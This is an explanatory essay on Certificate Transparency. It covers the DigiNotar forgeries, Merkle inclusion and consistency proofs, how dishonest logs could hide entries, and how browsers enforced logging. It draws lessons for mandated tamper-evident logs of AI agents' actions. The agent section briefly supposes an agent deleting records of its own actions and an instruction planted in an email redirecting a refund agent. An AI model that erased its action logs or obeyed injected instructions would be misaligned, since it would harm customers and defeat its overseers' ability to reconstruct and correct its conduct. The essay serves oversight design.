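# Mandating Verifiable Logs for AI Agents: Lessons from Certificate Transparency

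## Website certificates, public logs and AI agents: the background

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to identify themselves to browsers. Google engineers Ben Laurie and Adam Langley proposed it in November 2011, a few months after an intruder at a Dutch company forged certificates for Google and dozens of other names. Nearly every website certificate now goes into these logs, because the major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. Anybody can read a log and check that the organisation running it has not removed or altered an entry.

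Verifiable logs now appeal to people who worry about AI agents, which are systems that send messages, run code and spend money with little step-by-step direction. They want records of agents' actions that the company running the agent cannot edit without being detected. Whether a rule could produce such records depends a good deal on why Certificate Transparency worked.

### Certificates, authorities and root stores

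A website that offers encrypted connections has two mathematically related keys. It gives the public key to every visitor and keeps the private key secret, and only the holder of the private key can complete the connection. But a public key doesn't show who owns it. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone who controls the network between a customer and a bank exploits this by offering their own key, posing as the bank, and reading everything before passing it along.

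A certificate is a signed file that a browser uses to check which key belongs to which website, and for what period. *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (Mueller, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 proposal. Certificates are signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that, according to the network company Cloudflare, receives requests for certificates and verifies that the requester controls the domain. For example, the CA might ask the applicant to place a particular file on the site, which only someone in control of the site could do. For most certificates the CA checks nothing more, so it doesn't assess whether the applicant runs an honest business.

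A browser also checks whether the CA is trusted, using a root store, the list of certificate authorities that a browser or operating system trusts. A CA on the list usually signs certificates for intermediate authorities, which in turn sign the certificates for sites. The browser follows this chain of signatures and accepts the site if the chain ends at a listed root. Netscape set the pattern in September 1995, when it shipped its Navigator 2 browser with roots already installed. A Utah law of the same year instead made a state agency the root authority, and several other states and countries copied or considered that model. According to Mueller, the browser makers' lists prevailed over the government model. Four companies and foundations (Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and Google) now maintain the main root stores, and about 200 major certificate issuers operate under them.

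Every CA on the list can sign certificates for any domain. Laurie, in *Certificate Transparency*, an article for the magazine *acmqueue*, complained that the web had come to rely on several hundred "supposedly trusted parties", all with this power. Even if a bank buys its certificates from the most careful CA in the world, a careless CA can sign another certificate for the same bank, and browsers will accept it just as readily. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, therefore calls each of the hundreds of root authorities a single point of failure.

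How broadly a certificate authority (CA) is trusted doesn't depend on its size either. In Unmitigated Risk's *Safeguarding Internet Trust* (2024), the security engineer Ryan Hurst pointed to CAs that issue a few dozen or a few hundred certificates a year and are trusted as broadly as those that issue millions. Mistakes remain common. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, listed 75 compliance incidents at CAs, 17 of which were some form of misissuance, which means issuing a certificate that breaks the rules. The most serious kind is a certificate that the domain's owner never authorised, but most mistakes are far less serious.

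### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA) that served ordinary websites and the Dutch government. The fullest account of its collapse is *Black Tulip* (2012) by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the break-in. An intruder got into the company's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the segment that held the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 forged certificates and warned that the list was incomplete.

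DigiNotar noticed the forgeries on 19 July, when a routine test that staff had repaired found certificates that did not match the office records. The company revoked the forgeries it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem, but it had missed at least one, a certificate valid for every address under google.com. For weeks in August, an attacker used that certificate to intercept traffic meant for Google, probably by feeding false addresses to the servers that direct users to websites. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The firm called this a very rough guide to the number of people affected, since several users can share one address and one user can appear under several.

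The attack was discovered almost by luck. Chrome had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's own domains, so it warned a Gmail user in Iran, who posted the warning on a Google support forum on 28 August. Browsers without such a list accepted the forged certificate because it chained to a trusted root. Google had nowhere to look up certificates issued in its name.

Within days the browser makers dropped DigiNotar from their root stores, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. According to Laurie, the Dutch government relied on DigiNotar's root, and losing it interrupted car sales, customs clearance and cross-border electricity purchases.

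Fox-IT found that DigiNotar had kept most of its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. The intruder had full administrative rights and had deleted or manipulated database records. Investigators could therefore use suspicious entries only as inconclusive evidence and could infer nothing from their absence, so Fox-IT could not rule out further undetected forgeries. Every certificate from the affected authorities became suspect, including the genuine ones.

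### What the 2013 standard set out to do

*Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 22 November 2011) aimed mainly to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a certificate authority to issue a certificate for a domain without the domain owner's knowledge. Its second goal was to protect users from bad certificates.

Other proposed remedies had drawbacks. One was to let every site declare a list of acceptable keys, like the list in Chrome that had just proved useful. Laurie explained why Google chose a different approach: a site that loses its key becomes unreachable until its declaration expires, declarations that expire quickly give little protection, and a list built into the browser cannot cover the whole web. Another proposal had independent observers scan the web and report whether they had seen a given certificate before, but an unfamiliar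 certificate might simply be a recent renewal.

The two engineers also decided early that logging had to be mandatory. ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2011), posted on Langley's blog a week after the paper, drew this lesson from an earlier protection that lets a site tell browsers to insist on encryption. That protection was effective and easy to switch on, but few sites, even among those under attack, had done so despite much evangelism. The new scheme would eventually be "required for everybody". Because certificates expire and need renewal, browsers could phase in the requirement by demanding logging only for certificates issued after a certain date.

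The design became RFC 6962, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, released as "experimental" in June 2013. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) wrote in *Certificate Transparency* that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue" but ensure that interested parties, particularly those named in certificates, can detect it. A log accepts a forged certificate if it chains to a known CA, because the log has no way to check whether the owner asked for it. Someone still has to look for misissued certificates and act on them. Laurie and colleagues referred owners to "existing business mechanisms" for that action. Treitz likewise places punishment outside the protocol, whose task is to identify the party at fault without blaming anyone innocent.

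### One certificate, from request to page load

Suppose a bakery owns the domain bakery.example and wants a certificate. It sends a request to a certificate authority (CA), which checks that the bakery controls the domain.

Before issuing a certificate, the CA signs a precertificate, which has the same contents plus a deliberate flaw that makes browsers reject it. The standard treats a wrongly signed precertificate as misissuance in its own right, so a CA cannot excuse a bad one as a draft. The CA submits the precertificate to two or more logs. Each log confirms that the chain of signatures leads to a root it accepts, which keeps out spam and ties the entry to an issuer. The log then returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to publish the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours. It publishes the entry by adding it to a Merkle tree, a structure of digital fingerprints that exposes any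 later alteration. The CA copies the receipts into the finished certificate and delivers it to the bakery, which can install it without knowing that logs exist.

When a customer opens the site, the browser checks that the certificate names bakery.example, that it has not expired, that its chain ends in the root store, and that it carries valid receipts from logs the browser recognises. The browser does not contact a log while the page loads. Langley had insisted on this in the ImperialViolet post because hotel login pages, proxies and firewalls often block every server except the one the user is trying to reach, and browsers end up skipping checks that often fail.

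Meanwhile, a monitor, which is a person or service that checks the logs for entries that should not exist, downloads the day's additions and tells the bakery that a certificate for its domain has appeared. The bakery ordered that certificate, so there is no problem. If the monitor later reports a certificate from a CA that the bakery has never dealt with, something is wrong, and the bakery is best placed to know. *Transparency Logs*, an explanatory article from transparency.dev, a project that develops such logs, says that only the domain owner can verify that a certificate was not misissued.

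If browsers had enforced all this in July 2011, the DigiNotar intruder could have submitted the google.com certificate to the logs, exposing it to Google within about a day, or kept it out and had browsers refuse it for lack of receipts. The protection would still have had gaps. A logged forgery works until somebody spots it and browsers stop accepting it, so the victims in Iran might have faced days of interception instead of weeks. A corrupt log could also issue a receipt and never publish the entry, and Treitz found that plain CT does depend on an honest log. But to exploit that gap, the intruder would have needed to subvert the logs as well as the CA.

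### AI agents and their logs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. As of late 2026, a typical agent consists of a large language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The model receives a task and requests an action, such as searching a mailbox, running a script or making a payment. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model requests the next action, until the task is finished or somebody stops it. A person may approve every step, only the risky ones, or none. Larger jobs can involve several agents that hand work to one another.

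The program that runs an AI agent usually logs the agent's actions as they happen. A typical entry gives the time, the agent and model version, the instruction the agent was following, the tool it called, the inputs it supplied, the permission that allowed the call, and the result. Companies keep these logs to find bugs, work out costs, and reconstruct what happened when a customer complains.

Suppose a retailer's refund agent sends one customer's money to a stranger's account. The customer wants to know whether the agent misread a message, an employee had told it to skip a check, or a third party had planted an instruction in an email. The answer is in the log, but the retailer's own administrators can edit the database that holds it, and the retailer has a motive to delete damaging entries before a court or regulator asks for them. An intruder could also delete them, as happened at DigiNotar,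 and so could the agent itself if its permissions extend to the machine that stores the records. Even an honest retailer cannot prove to the customer that the log is intact.

A verifiable log lets readers check, without trusting its operator, that entries are present and that none has been altered or removed. Such a log would settle that part of the dispute. According to transparency.dev, operators already use these logs to make tampering with software and AI models detectable, though recording which model a company released is much simpler than recording what an agent did with it. The same article warns that "Lies can also be recorded in logs." The mathematics also can't show that the retailer logged every action, so a company could hide a payment by never logging it.

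Certificate Transparency (CT) worked because browsers could refuse certificates that weren't logged. An attacker can't use a forged certificate unless a browser accepts it, and a handful of organisations decide what browsers accept. As Mueller notes, these organisations have no formal authority over certificate authorities (CAs), but they can add a CA to the root store or remove it, and that was enough to enforce logging. An agent's actions don't depend on a similar check. An email reaches its recipient and a deleted file stays deleted whether or not anyone logged the step, and a person can run an agent on their own computer using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Who could refuse an agent's unlogged actions, and if nobody can, what could the law do instead?

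## How a log proves what it contains

Certificate Transparency (CT) arranges a log's entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value commits to every entry beneath it. With that value, a reader needs less than a kilobyte of further data to check that an entry is in the log. If the log were a plain list, a reader who wanted to be sure that nobody had changed it would have to download the whole list again every day and compare it with an old copy, which few people would do for hundreds of millions of certificates.

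### Building a tree of eight entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. CT uses SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

Suppose a log holds eight entries, E1 to E8, each containing a certificate and the time at which the log accepted it. The operator builds the tree from the bottom up:

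1. Hash each entry. This gives eight leaf hashes, h1 to h8.
2. Join neighbouring leaf hashes in pairs and hash each pair. This gives h12, h34, h56 and h78.
3. Join and hash those in pairs, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. Join and hash the last two. The result is the top hash.

```
                     top
               /             \
         h1234                 h5678
        /     \               /     \
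     h12       h34         h56       h78
     / \       / \         / \       / \
   h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

If somebody alters E5, h5 changes, and so do h56, h5678 and the top hash. The top hash therefore fixes all eight entries and their order.

The 2013 standard defines the hash of an entry d as SHA-256(0x00 || d) and the hash of a pair as SHA-256(0x01 || left || right), where || means joining end to end. The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Laurie and colleagues also specified that when the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below the total, so a tree of six entries has four on the left and two on the right.

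The operator then signs the top hash together with the number of entries and the time. This signed tree head commits the operator to one exact version of the log.

### Proving that entry 5 is in the tree

Suppose a reader has E5 and the signed tree head. The operator can prove that E5 is in the log without showing the reader the other seven entries, by sending E5's position and the hashes h6, h78 and h1234. The reader hashes E5 to get h5, combines it with h6 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with the result. If the final hash matches the signed top hash, E5 is in the log.

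This is an inclusion proof. To fake one for a certificate that isn't in the tree, the operator would have to come up with different data that produces the same top hash, which means finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority (CA) that also runs logs, closed one of them in May 2026 at 144,660,325 entries. A tree with 27 levels can hold only 134,217,728 entries, so this one has 28. A proof therefore takes at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes, while the leaf hashes alone would take about 4.6 gigabytes.

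Proving that something is absent is much harder. Entries go into the tree in the order they arrive, so a certificate for bakery.example could be anywhere. Hicks (2023) explained in *SoK* that looking up particular certificates takes a proof that grows in proportion to the log. Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, proposed adding a small tree for each batch of new entries, sorted by reversed domain name. The entries on either side of the place where bakery.example belongs would then prove that the batch contains nothing for it. But their scheme needs a later version of the CT standard, and Treitz and Künnemann knew of no implementation that had adopted that version, so somebody still has to read every entry to confirm that a certificate is absent.

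### Proving that the log has only grown

Now suppose the reader saved a tree head when the log had six entries, and the log has since grown to eight. The old top hash was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator sends three hashes, h1234, h56 and h78, and the reader makes two calculations:

- Combining h1234 with h56 must give the old top hash.
- Combining h56 with h78 gives h5678, and combining h1234 with that must give the new top hash.

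Since h1234 and h56 appear in both calculations, the first six entries must be identical in the two trees, and h78 covers all the new entries. If the operator had since deleted E2 or changed a date in E5, no set of hashes would produce both top hashes. These three hashes are called a consistency proof. Some proofs are shorter. Between a tree of four entries and one of eight, the operator only has to send h5678, because the reader already has h1234 as the old top hash.

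| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof, at most | Consistency proof, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 hashes (96 bytes) | 4 hashes (128 bytes) |
| 144,660,325 | 28 hashes (896 bytes) | 29 hashes (928 bytes) |
| 926,067,188 | 30 hashes (960 bytes) | 31 hashes (992 bytes) |

The last row describes another Let's Encrypt log, which closed in June 2026. It has more than six times as many entries as the log in the row above, and its proofs are 64 bytes longer.

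A reader often needs both kinds of proof. *SoK*, a 2022 survey by Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and other Google engineers, points out that the operator may prove inclusion against a different tree head from the one the reader already has. The reader must then check that the two heads belong to the same growing log.

### Why a receipt is only a promise

A browser opening a website gets neither kind of proof, only the logs' receipts.

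Putting receipts inside the certificate creates a circular problem. The CA's signature covers the whole certificate, including the receipts, so the CA needs them before it can sign. But a log needs a certificate before it can issue a receipt. The precertificate solves this by giving the log something to sign before the receipts exist. The log signs the precertificate's contents without the deliberate flaw, along with the time. The browser takes the receipts out of the finished certificate, reconstructs what the log signed, and checks the signature using the log's public key from its list of trusted logs.

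However, the log usually signs the receipt before adding the entry to its tree. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, the main reason is to let CAs issue certificates without waiting for a slow computation. The standard therefore gives each log a maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours, to publish what it has promised. When the log issues the receipt, no tree head covers the new entry, so the log can't provide an inclusion proof. Even an honest operator can break the promise if the log fails with entries still waiting.

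Newer logs have almost eliminated the wait. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation* (2024) described log software that adds an entry to the tree before issuing the receipt. According to *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, the software adds a batch every second, so the CA waits about 0.7 seconds on average. The receipt also gives the entry's position in the tree, but this doesn't prove that the entry is there, because a dishonest operator can write any position. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025), Matthew McPherrin also noted that a log of this type could still assign an entry its position, sign the receipt, and publish the tree later.

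The receipt is still useful as evidence. It carries the log's signature, so the log's operator cannot later deny having seen the certificate. If the merge delay has passed and the operator can't produce the entry, the receipt shows that the operator broke its promise to include the certificate. Detecting this requires someone who has the receipt to ask for the entry.

### How a dishonest log can cheat

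The simplest attack is to leave a certificate out of the logs. An attacker controls a CA and has the cooperation of enough logs. The CA issues a forged certificate for a bank, and the logs sign receipts for it but never publish the entry. Browsers accept the certificate because the receipts are valid, but the bank's monitor can't find it in the logs.

The other way is a split view, in which an operator shows different contents to different readers. It could keep one tree with the forged certificate and another without it, then show the first to victims and the second to monitors. Both trees can grow correctly, so everyone's inclusion and consistency proofs pass. As Dahlberg and Pulls observed, such proofs have limited value "if everybody observes different (but valid) versions of the log".

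A split view is risky for the operator because it is permanent. Once the two trees differ in one entry, no consistency proof can connect them, and anybody who obtains a tree head from each has signed proof of the fraud. Laurie and colleagues expected both kinds of cheating to be "promptly and publicly detectable". Detection depended on browsers or other parties asking for proofs and comparing tree heads, but most of this checking never happened.

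### Checking inclusion in the browser

A browser could ask the log for an inclusion proof whenever it receives a certificate. This would slow page loading, and the request would fail when the connection to the log is blocked, the problem that worried Langley. It would also reveal the user's browsing history to log operators, since every request identifies a website. Treitz and Künnemann found that Chrome, Firefox and Safari make no such checks. They had no information about Edge or Brave.

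Laurie and colleagues suggested asking for proofs in batches, or asking a trusted third party instead of the log. Meiklejohn and colleagues reviewed many such proposals and found that they generally left a second problem unsolved. A browser that discovers a certificate is missing from the log has to tell somebody, and the report reveals which site the user visited.

Inclusion checks alone wouldn't stop a split view, in which a log's operator shows browsers and monitors different trees. The operator could tell them apart because a browser requests a proof for one certificate, while a monitor downloads the whole log.

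The certificate could instead carry its own proof. Google (2026) announced that Chrome was developing Merkle Tree Certificates with partners, mainly because signatures that can withstand quantum computers are large. A CA would sign one tree head covering perhaps millions of certificates, and each website would send browsers a short inclusion proof. Browsers could check this proof without contacting anyone, rather than rely on a log's promise to include the certificate. The design was still an Internet Engineering Task Force draft in April 2026, when Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) published the third revision of *Merkle Tree Certificates*. Someone would still need to make sure that browsers and monitors were looking at the same tree.

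### Comparing tree heads by gossip

Gossip is designed to detect split views. Browsers, monitors and others exchange the tree heads they have received, and any two that conflict prove that the operator presented different versions of the log. Tree heads are small and don't reveal which sites a user has visited, so sharing them seems harmless.

The 2013 standard said that all clients should gossip but left the method to a separate document, which expired as a draft in 2018. Browsers have no standard way to contact one another, and home routers and firewalls often block direct connections between them. One proposal used websites as go-betweens, and another had each browser send its tree heads to an auditor it trusted. According to Treitz and Künnemann, nobody implemented gossip.

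It is also less private than it first appears. A tree head helps catch omission only if the browser has checked that the site's certificate is in that tree, and that check requires the request that reveals the site.

### Chrome's audit of a sample of receipts

*Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes Chrome's more modest system, in which browsers send Google a random sample of the certificates and receipts they encounter, and Google checks that the logs published the certificates. At first it covered only people who had agreed to share extra security data. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) proposed extending it to everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites.

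For these users, the browser at first sends Google only the first part of a log entry's hash, which many entries share, according to the source code of Chromium (2020), the open-source project behind Chrome. Google returns the matching entries it knows. If the browser's entry should be among them and isn't, the browser uploads the certificate, its receipts and the site's name. Joe DeBlasio of Chrome's CT team confirmed in October 2023 that the default setting worked this way, in a discussion that began with Wang (2022), *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* Treitz and Künnemann call the audit opt-in, but that describes only the first version.

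The sample is tiny. When Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, asked about the rate, the Chrome engineer Chris Thompson answered that it was 1 in 10,000 and that most users would make few audits or none. If browsers audit a certificate with probability p, and an attacker sends forged certificates to n of them, Treitz and Künnemann give the chance of detection as

1 − (1 − p)^n

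At Chrome's rate, an attack on 100 participating browsers has about a 1% chance of detection. The chance reaches 50% at roughly 7,000 browsers and 95% at roughly 30,000. An attack as large as the one that followed the DigiNotar break-in, which affected almost 300,000 addresses, would almost certainly be detected if the reports reached Google. Stark and Thompson warned that an attacker who controls the victim's network could block the reports, or could identify participating users and avoid attacking them.

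The audit has caught certificates that were missing from logs because of operators' mistakes, but it does very little against a deliberate attack on a few people. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the audit "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack", and that its rate would have to rise by several orders of magnitude to change that.

Privacy makes such an increase difficult. Lehmkuhl found that Chrome's privacy analysis had ignored how much people's browsing is concentrated on popular sites. Once popularity is considered, a partial hash would usually leave only about two plausible sites. DeBlasio accepted the point but thought the leak was small while Chrome audited so few connections.

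### What Treitz and Künnemann proved

In September 2026, Treitz and Künnemann published an analysis of what each of these arrangements can guarantee. They wrote a formal model of the CAs, logs, monitors, browsers and domain owners, and analysed it with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks and can prove there are none. In the model, an attacker can read, block and forge messages on the network and can take over a CA, a log or a monitor, but cannot break the cryptography.

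No version of Certificate Transparency stops a corrupt certificate authority from signing a forged certificate, so Treitz and Künnemann asked whether the evidence always identifies every party that caused the forgery, and never an innocent one. Hicks reported that Chase and Meiklejohn had already proved that evidence can implicate a log that promised to include an entry and didn't. Treitz and Künnemann also wanted evidence against the certificate authority, even when a log is helping to hide the forgery.

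| System | Who must be honest for the evidence to identify the CA | Can it identify a log that hides entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CT | The monitor and the logs | No |
| CT with gossip | The monitor and the logs | Yes, if the monitor is honest |
| CT with receipt auditing | The monitor | Yes, if the monitor is honest |

Plain CT fails without honest logs because a dishonest log can leave out a certificate (the omission attack), and a monitor can't accuse a CA over a certificate it has never seen. In practice the attacker needs two logs run by different operators, because browsers require receipts from two of the seven or eight operators in the pool. Treitz and Künnemann concluded that CT tolerates at most one dishonest operator in the pool, since an attacker can choose which logs to use.

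Receipt auditing doesn't require honest logs because the browser sends the monitor the certificate itself. The certificate carries the CA's signature, so the monitor can compare it with what the domain owner says and accuse the CA even if no log published it. The certificate also carries the logs' receipts, which the monitor can use as evidence against any log that hid the entry.

Gossip gives the monitor only a tree head, which carries the log's signature but not the CA's. If the log's operator then refuses to show the entries behind that tree head, the monitor can detect that the operator is lying. But it can't determine whether the missing certificate was forged or genuine, so it has no evidence against any CA.

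These guarantees rest on several assumptions. The monitor must know which certificates are genuine, and it can learn this only from the domain owners. The auditing result covers only the certificates that browsers submit, which are a very small share at Chrome's present rate. The model assumes that Merkle proofs work perfectly and that the connection to the log is secure. Without a secure connection, an attacker could replay an old reply and make an honest log look guilty. The gossip result holds only if enough browsers check inclusion before they share a tree head.

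The largest assumption is that the monitor is honest. If a browser reports a forged certificate and the monitor ignores it, the audit fails, and only Google's monitor receives Chrome's reports. In effect, auditing replaces trust in the logs with trust in Google. Treitz and Künnemann showed that monitors could also be held to account if they gave browsers signed receipts, which a domain owner could later produce as evidence. They presented this as a demonstration and did not develop it into a practical proposal.

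A mandate for verifiable logs would face the same problem. If it relies on receipts, somebody independent of the log operator has to collect them and check that the entries appeared in the log, often enough to make cheating risky.

### What the proofs cannot show

None of these proofs shows that an entry is true. The inclusion proof for a forged certificate is as valid as any other.

Whether outsiders can spot a false entry depends on what the log records. The article from transparency.dev describes a log of software packages for the programming language Go, in which anyone can check that no version of a package appears with two different hashes. In a log of firmware for a small computer called the USB Armory, anyone can rebuild the program from its published source code and compare the result with the entry. Certificates are harder to check, since only the domain owner knows whether they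 were authorised. The retailer's refund log would have the same limit. It could prove that the retailer recorded a payment, but not that the payment arrived or that anyone had approved it.

The proofs also do not show that everything was logged. If a CA issues a ninth certificate but never sends it to the log, no hash in the tree of eight entries changes, which is why CT needs browsers to refuse unlogged certificates.

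## Getting every certificate logged: how browsers enforced it

Browsers got almost every certificate into the logs by refusing, in stages, certificates that came without receipts. In January 2015, Chrome began removing a badge from websites with unlogged certificates. By the end of 2025, Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software all blocked such sites.

| Browser | Certificates that need receipts | Penalty for missing receipts | In force from |
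|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Extended-validation certificates | Loss of a badge | January 2015 |
| Chrome | Symantec certificates issued from June 2016 | Rejection | 2016 |
| Chrome 68 | All certificates issued after 30 April 2018 | Full-page warning | July 2018 |
| Apple | All certificates issued after 15 October 2018 | Rejection | Late 2018 |
| Firefox 135, desktop | All certificates | Error page | February 2025 |
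| Firefox 145, Android | All certificates | Error page | Late 2025 |

"All certificates" here means those from certificate authorities (CAs) in the browser's root store. A company that runs a private CA for its own staff doesn't have to log the certificates it issues.

### From a lost badge to a blocked page

Chrome started with extended-validation certificates, for which the CA checks the applicant's legal identity as well as its control of the domain. At the time, Chrome showed the organisation's name next to the address of any site that had one. Under the new rule, a site without receipts lost the name, but it still loaded without a warning.

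This persuaded most CAs to comply, though they waited until the last moment. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) found that most began embedding receipts in December 2014, more than a year after Google announced the plan. Six of the eight researchers worked at Google and were judging their employer's project, but they also had Chrome data that outsiders lacked. To spare existing customers, Chrome carried a list of older extended-validation certificates that were in the logs but had no receipts. At first this list kept the badge on more than 70% of the connections concerned, and the share that lost it never rose above 4%. A few CAs ignored the rule. Verizon's Cybertrust service issued 8,556 extended-validation certificates between January 2015 and July 2018, and 8,550 of them had no embedded receipts.

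Chrome then imposed a harsher penalty on Symantec, which had misissued certificates. The browser rejected any certificate Symantec issued from 1 June 2016 onward that lacked a receipt. Several popular sites stopped working that September because they had accidentally chosen a Symantec option that hid their full names from the logs, which made their receipts invalid. Receipt problems briefly caused 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome, but the share fell to 0.3% by mid-October.

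In October 2016, *Announcement* (Sleevi, 2016) gave a year's notice that Chrome would stop trusting any new certificate without receipts. *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) moved the date to April 2018, mainly so that other browser makers could work on compatible rules. *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* (O'Brien, 2018) told CAs that the final rule covered certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Chrome 68 began showing full-page warnings in late July.

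The first announcement had little effect. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser et al., 2018) found that logging stayed fairly low until March 2018, when Let's Encrypt began logging more than two million precertificates a day. As in 2014, CAs acted weeks before the deadline.

Apple followed within months, with a cut-off of 15 October 2018 (Spann and Basile, 2018, *Apple Program Updates*). Firefox took more than six years longer. According to Stark and colleagues, an experimental check had slowed the browser, and its developers doubted that the security benefit justified the work. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2025) announced enforcement on desktop, and its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* reported the extension to Android.

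By then, Firefox could enforce logging with little risk of breaking sites. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, told site owners that a site that worked in Chrome and Safari should also work in Firefox. Keeler largely agreed with earlier critics inside Mozilla that the design was complicated for the modest security it delivered in practice. But a browser only has to check the signatures on the receipts, so it can skip the complicated part.

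### How much broke

In the week ending 1 February 2018, before Chrome's general logging rule took effect, 63% of the browser's encrypted connections already complied. Earlier pressure to log certain certificates explains part of this. Stark and colleagues found that, of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular, 27% had Symantec certificates and 13% had extended-validation certificates, with some overlap. Another 42% had certificates obtained by Cloudflare, which logged every certificate it served even where no browser required it.

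In the week ending 2 September 2018, about a month after Chrome 68 came out, Chrome required receipts on 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. About 0.2% of all connections therefore failed this requirement. Receipt problems caused 3.4% of the certificate errors that people saw when opening a page, up from 0.02% in February. None of the ten sites that caused the most errors supplied any receipts, and eight of them belonged to governments.

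Stark and colleagues concluded that Certificate Transparency (CT) had spread with very little breakage. Their figures support this for 2018, but they end when more than half of connections still fell outside the rule, mostly because the certificates predated it.

People who saw a CT warning clicked through it 49% of the time, compared with 28% for all the certificate warnings that Chrome let them bypass. Stark and colleagues also read 75 threads about the error in Chrome's help forum, many of them prompted by a 2016 bug that made outdated copies of Chrome reject properly logged sites. In 60% of the threads, somebody suggested or tried a wrong solution, such as turning off antivirus software. In 19%, somebody noted that the site worked in another browser. One user had downloaded a different browser and was starting to like it. Losing users this way is a risk for any browser that refuses certificates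 its competitors accept. It also weakens the protection, because an attacker's victim can switch browsers too.

### Why site owners had almost nothing to do

Browsers continued to accept certificates issued before the cut-off until they expired, so no site had to replace one early. A dishonest CA could exploit this exemption by backdating a certificate to avoid logging it, but the loophole shrank as the older certificates expired.

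CAs usually embedded the receipts in new certificates, so ordinary sites didn't need to send them separately. Few CAs had to change their systems for this to reach most of the web, because the five largest issued 99% of the certificates that Scheitle and colleagues counted in April 2018. Some large web companies preferred to have their servers send the receipts separately, and in February 2018 almost half of the receipts that Chrome received arrived this way.

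Key pinning, a rival scheme, relied on site owners to list the acceptable keys for their sites. It was notoriously hard to set up correctly, few sites adopted it, and Chrome decided to drop it. Stark and colleagues thought the difficulty might explain the low adoption, and they doubted that the first CT rule would have gone so smoothly if every site owner had needed to act.

The check also takes the browser very little time. In September 2018, Chrome took 1.9 milliseconds on average to check the receipts on a connection, and less than 13.3 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Checking the rest of the certificate took 88 milliseconds on average when Chrome couldn't reuse an earlier result.

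### The current receipt rules

Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, the number of embedded receipts depends on how long the certificate is valid:

- A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs receipts from two different logs.
- A certificate valid for longer needs receipts from three.
- In both cases, at least two of the receipts must come from logs run by different operators.
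- At least one must come from a log that Chrome still recognises when it makes the check. The others may come from logs that have since retired, provided they issued the receipts before retiring.

The last rule lets Chrome retire a log without breaking every certificate that relied on it. If the server sends the receipts separately, two are enough, but both must come from logs that Chrome currently recognises. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) describes essentially the same thresholds for Firefox.

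Chrome also stops enforcing the rules if its list of logs is more than 70 days old. Google publishes a new list every day, and Chrome normally downloads it automatically. But a laptop that has been switched off for four months is missing any logs added since then, and without the time limit, Chrome would reject good certificates that rely on them. The limit also means that 70 days after Chrome accepts a new log, every copy of Chrome that still enforces the rules has that log on its list, so CAs can use it safely. But a browser that cannot update loses the protection, and an attacker who blocked its updates for long enough could use an unlogged certificate.

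Companies can switch off the check, but only on devices and accounts they manage. According to Chromium's documentation, an administrator can exempt particular hostnames, certificates issued to a particular organisation, or certain old CAs that some platforms still trust. A hospital can therefore use an unlogged certificate on an internal system, but a member of the public who visits that system will still see the warning.

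### Refusal without punishment

A CA that issues a certificate without enough receipts breaks no rule. Google Chrome's policy states that this isn't misissuance, but that such a certificate will "simply fail to validate". Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* explains that logging is technically optional for CAs, but Chrome's large share of the browser market makes it compulsory in practice.

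Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a certain period, usually six months, so CAs have to move to new logs twice a year. By 29 November 2025, for example, they needed logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027. Google's two logs for that period weren't ready for general use in Chrome, because somebody had set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. Two logs run by the CA DigiCert were missing from Apple's list. Anyone who read the published lists could see both problems, and plenty of other logs were available.

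Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, reported in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (agwa.name, 2025) that 16 CAs had bungled the change and issued certificates that some or all major browsers would reject. He searched SSLMate's 51-terabyte copy of the logs for precertificates sent to the four problem logs, then checked whether the finished certificates had enough receipts from other logs. One of the CAs, Cybertrust Japan, also dropped part of the data in receipts from newer logs, which made the signatures invalid.

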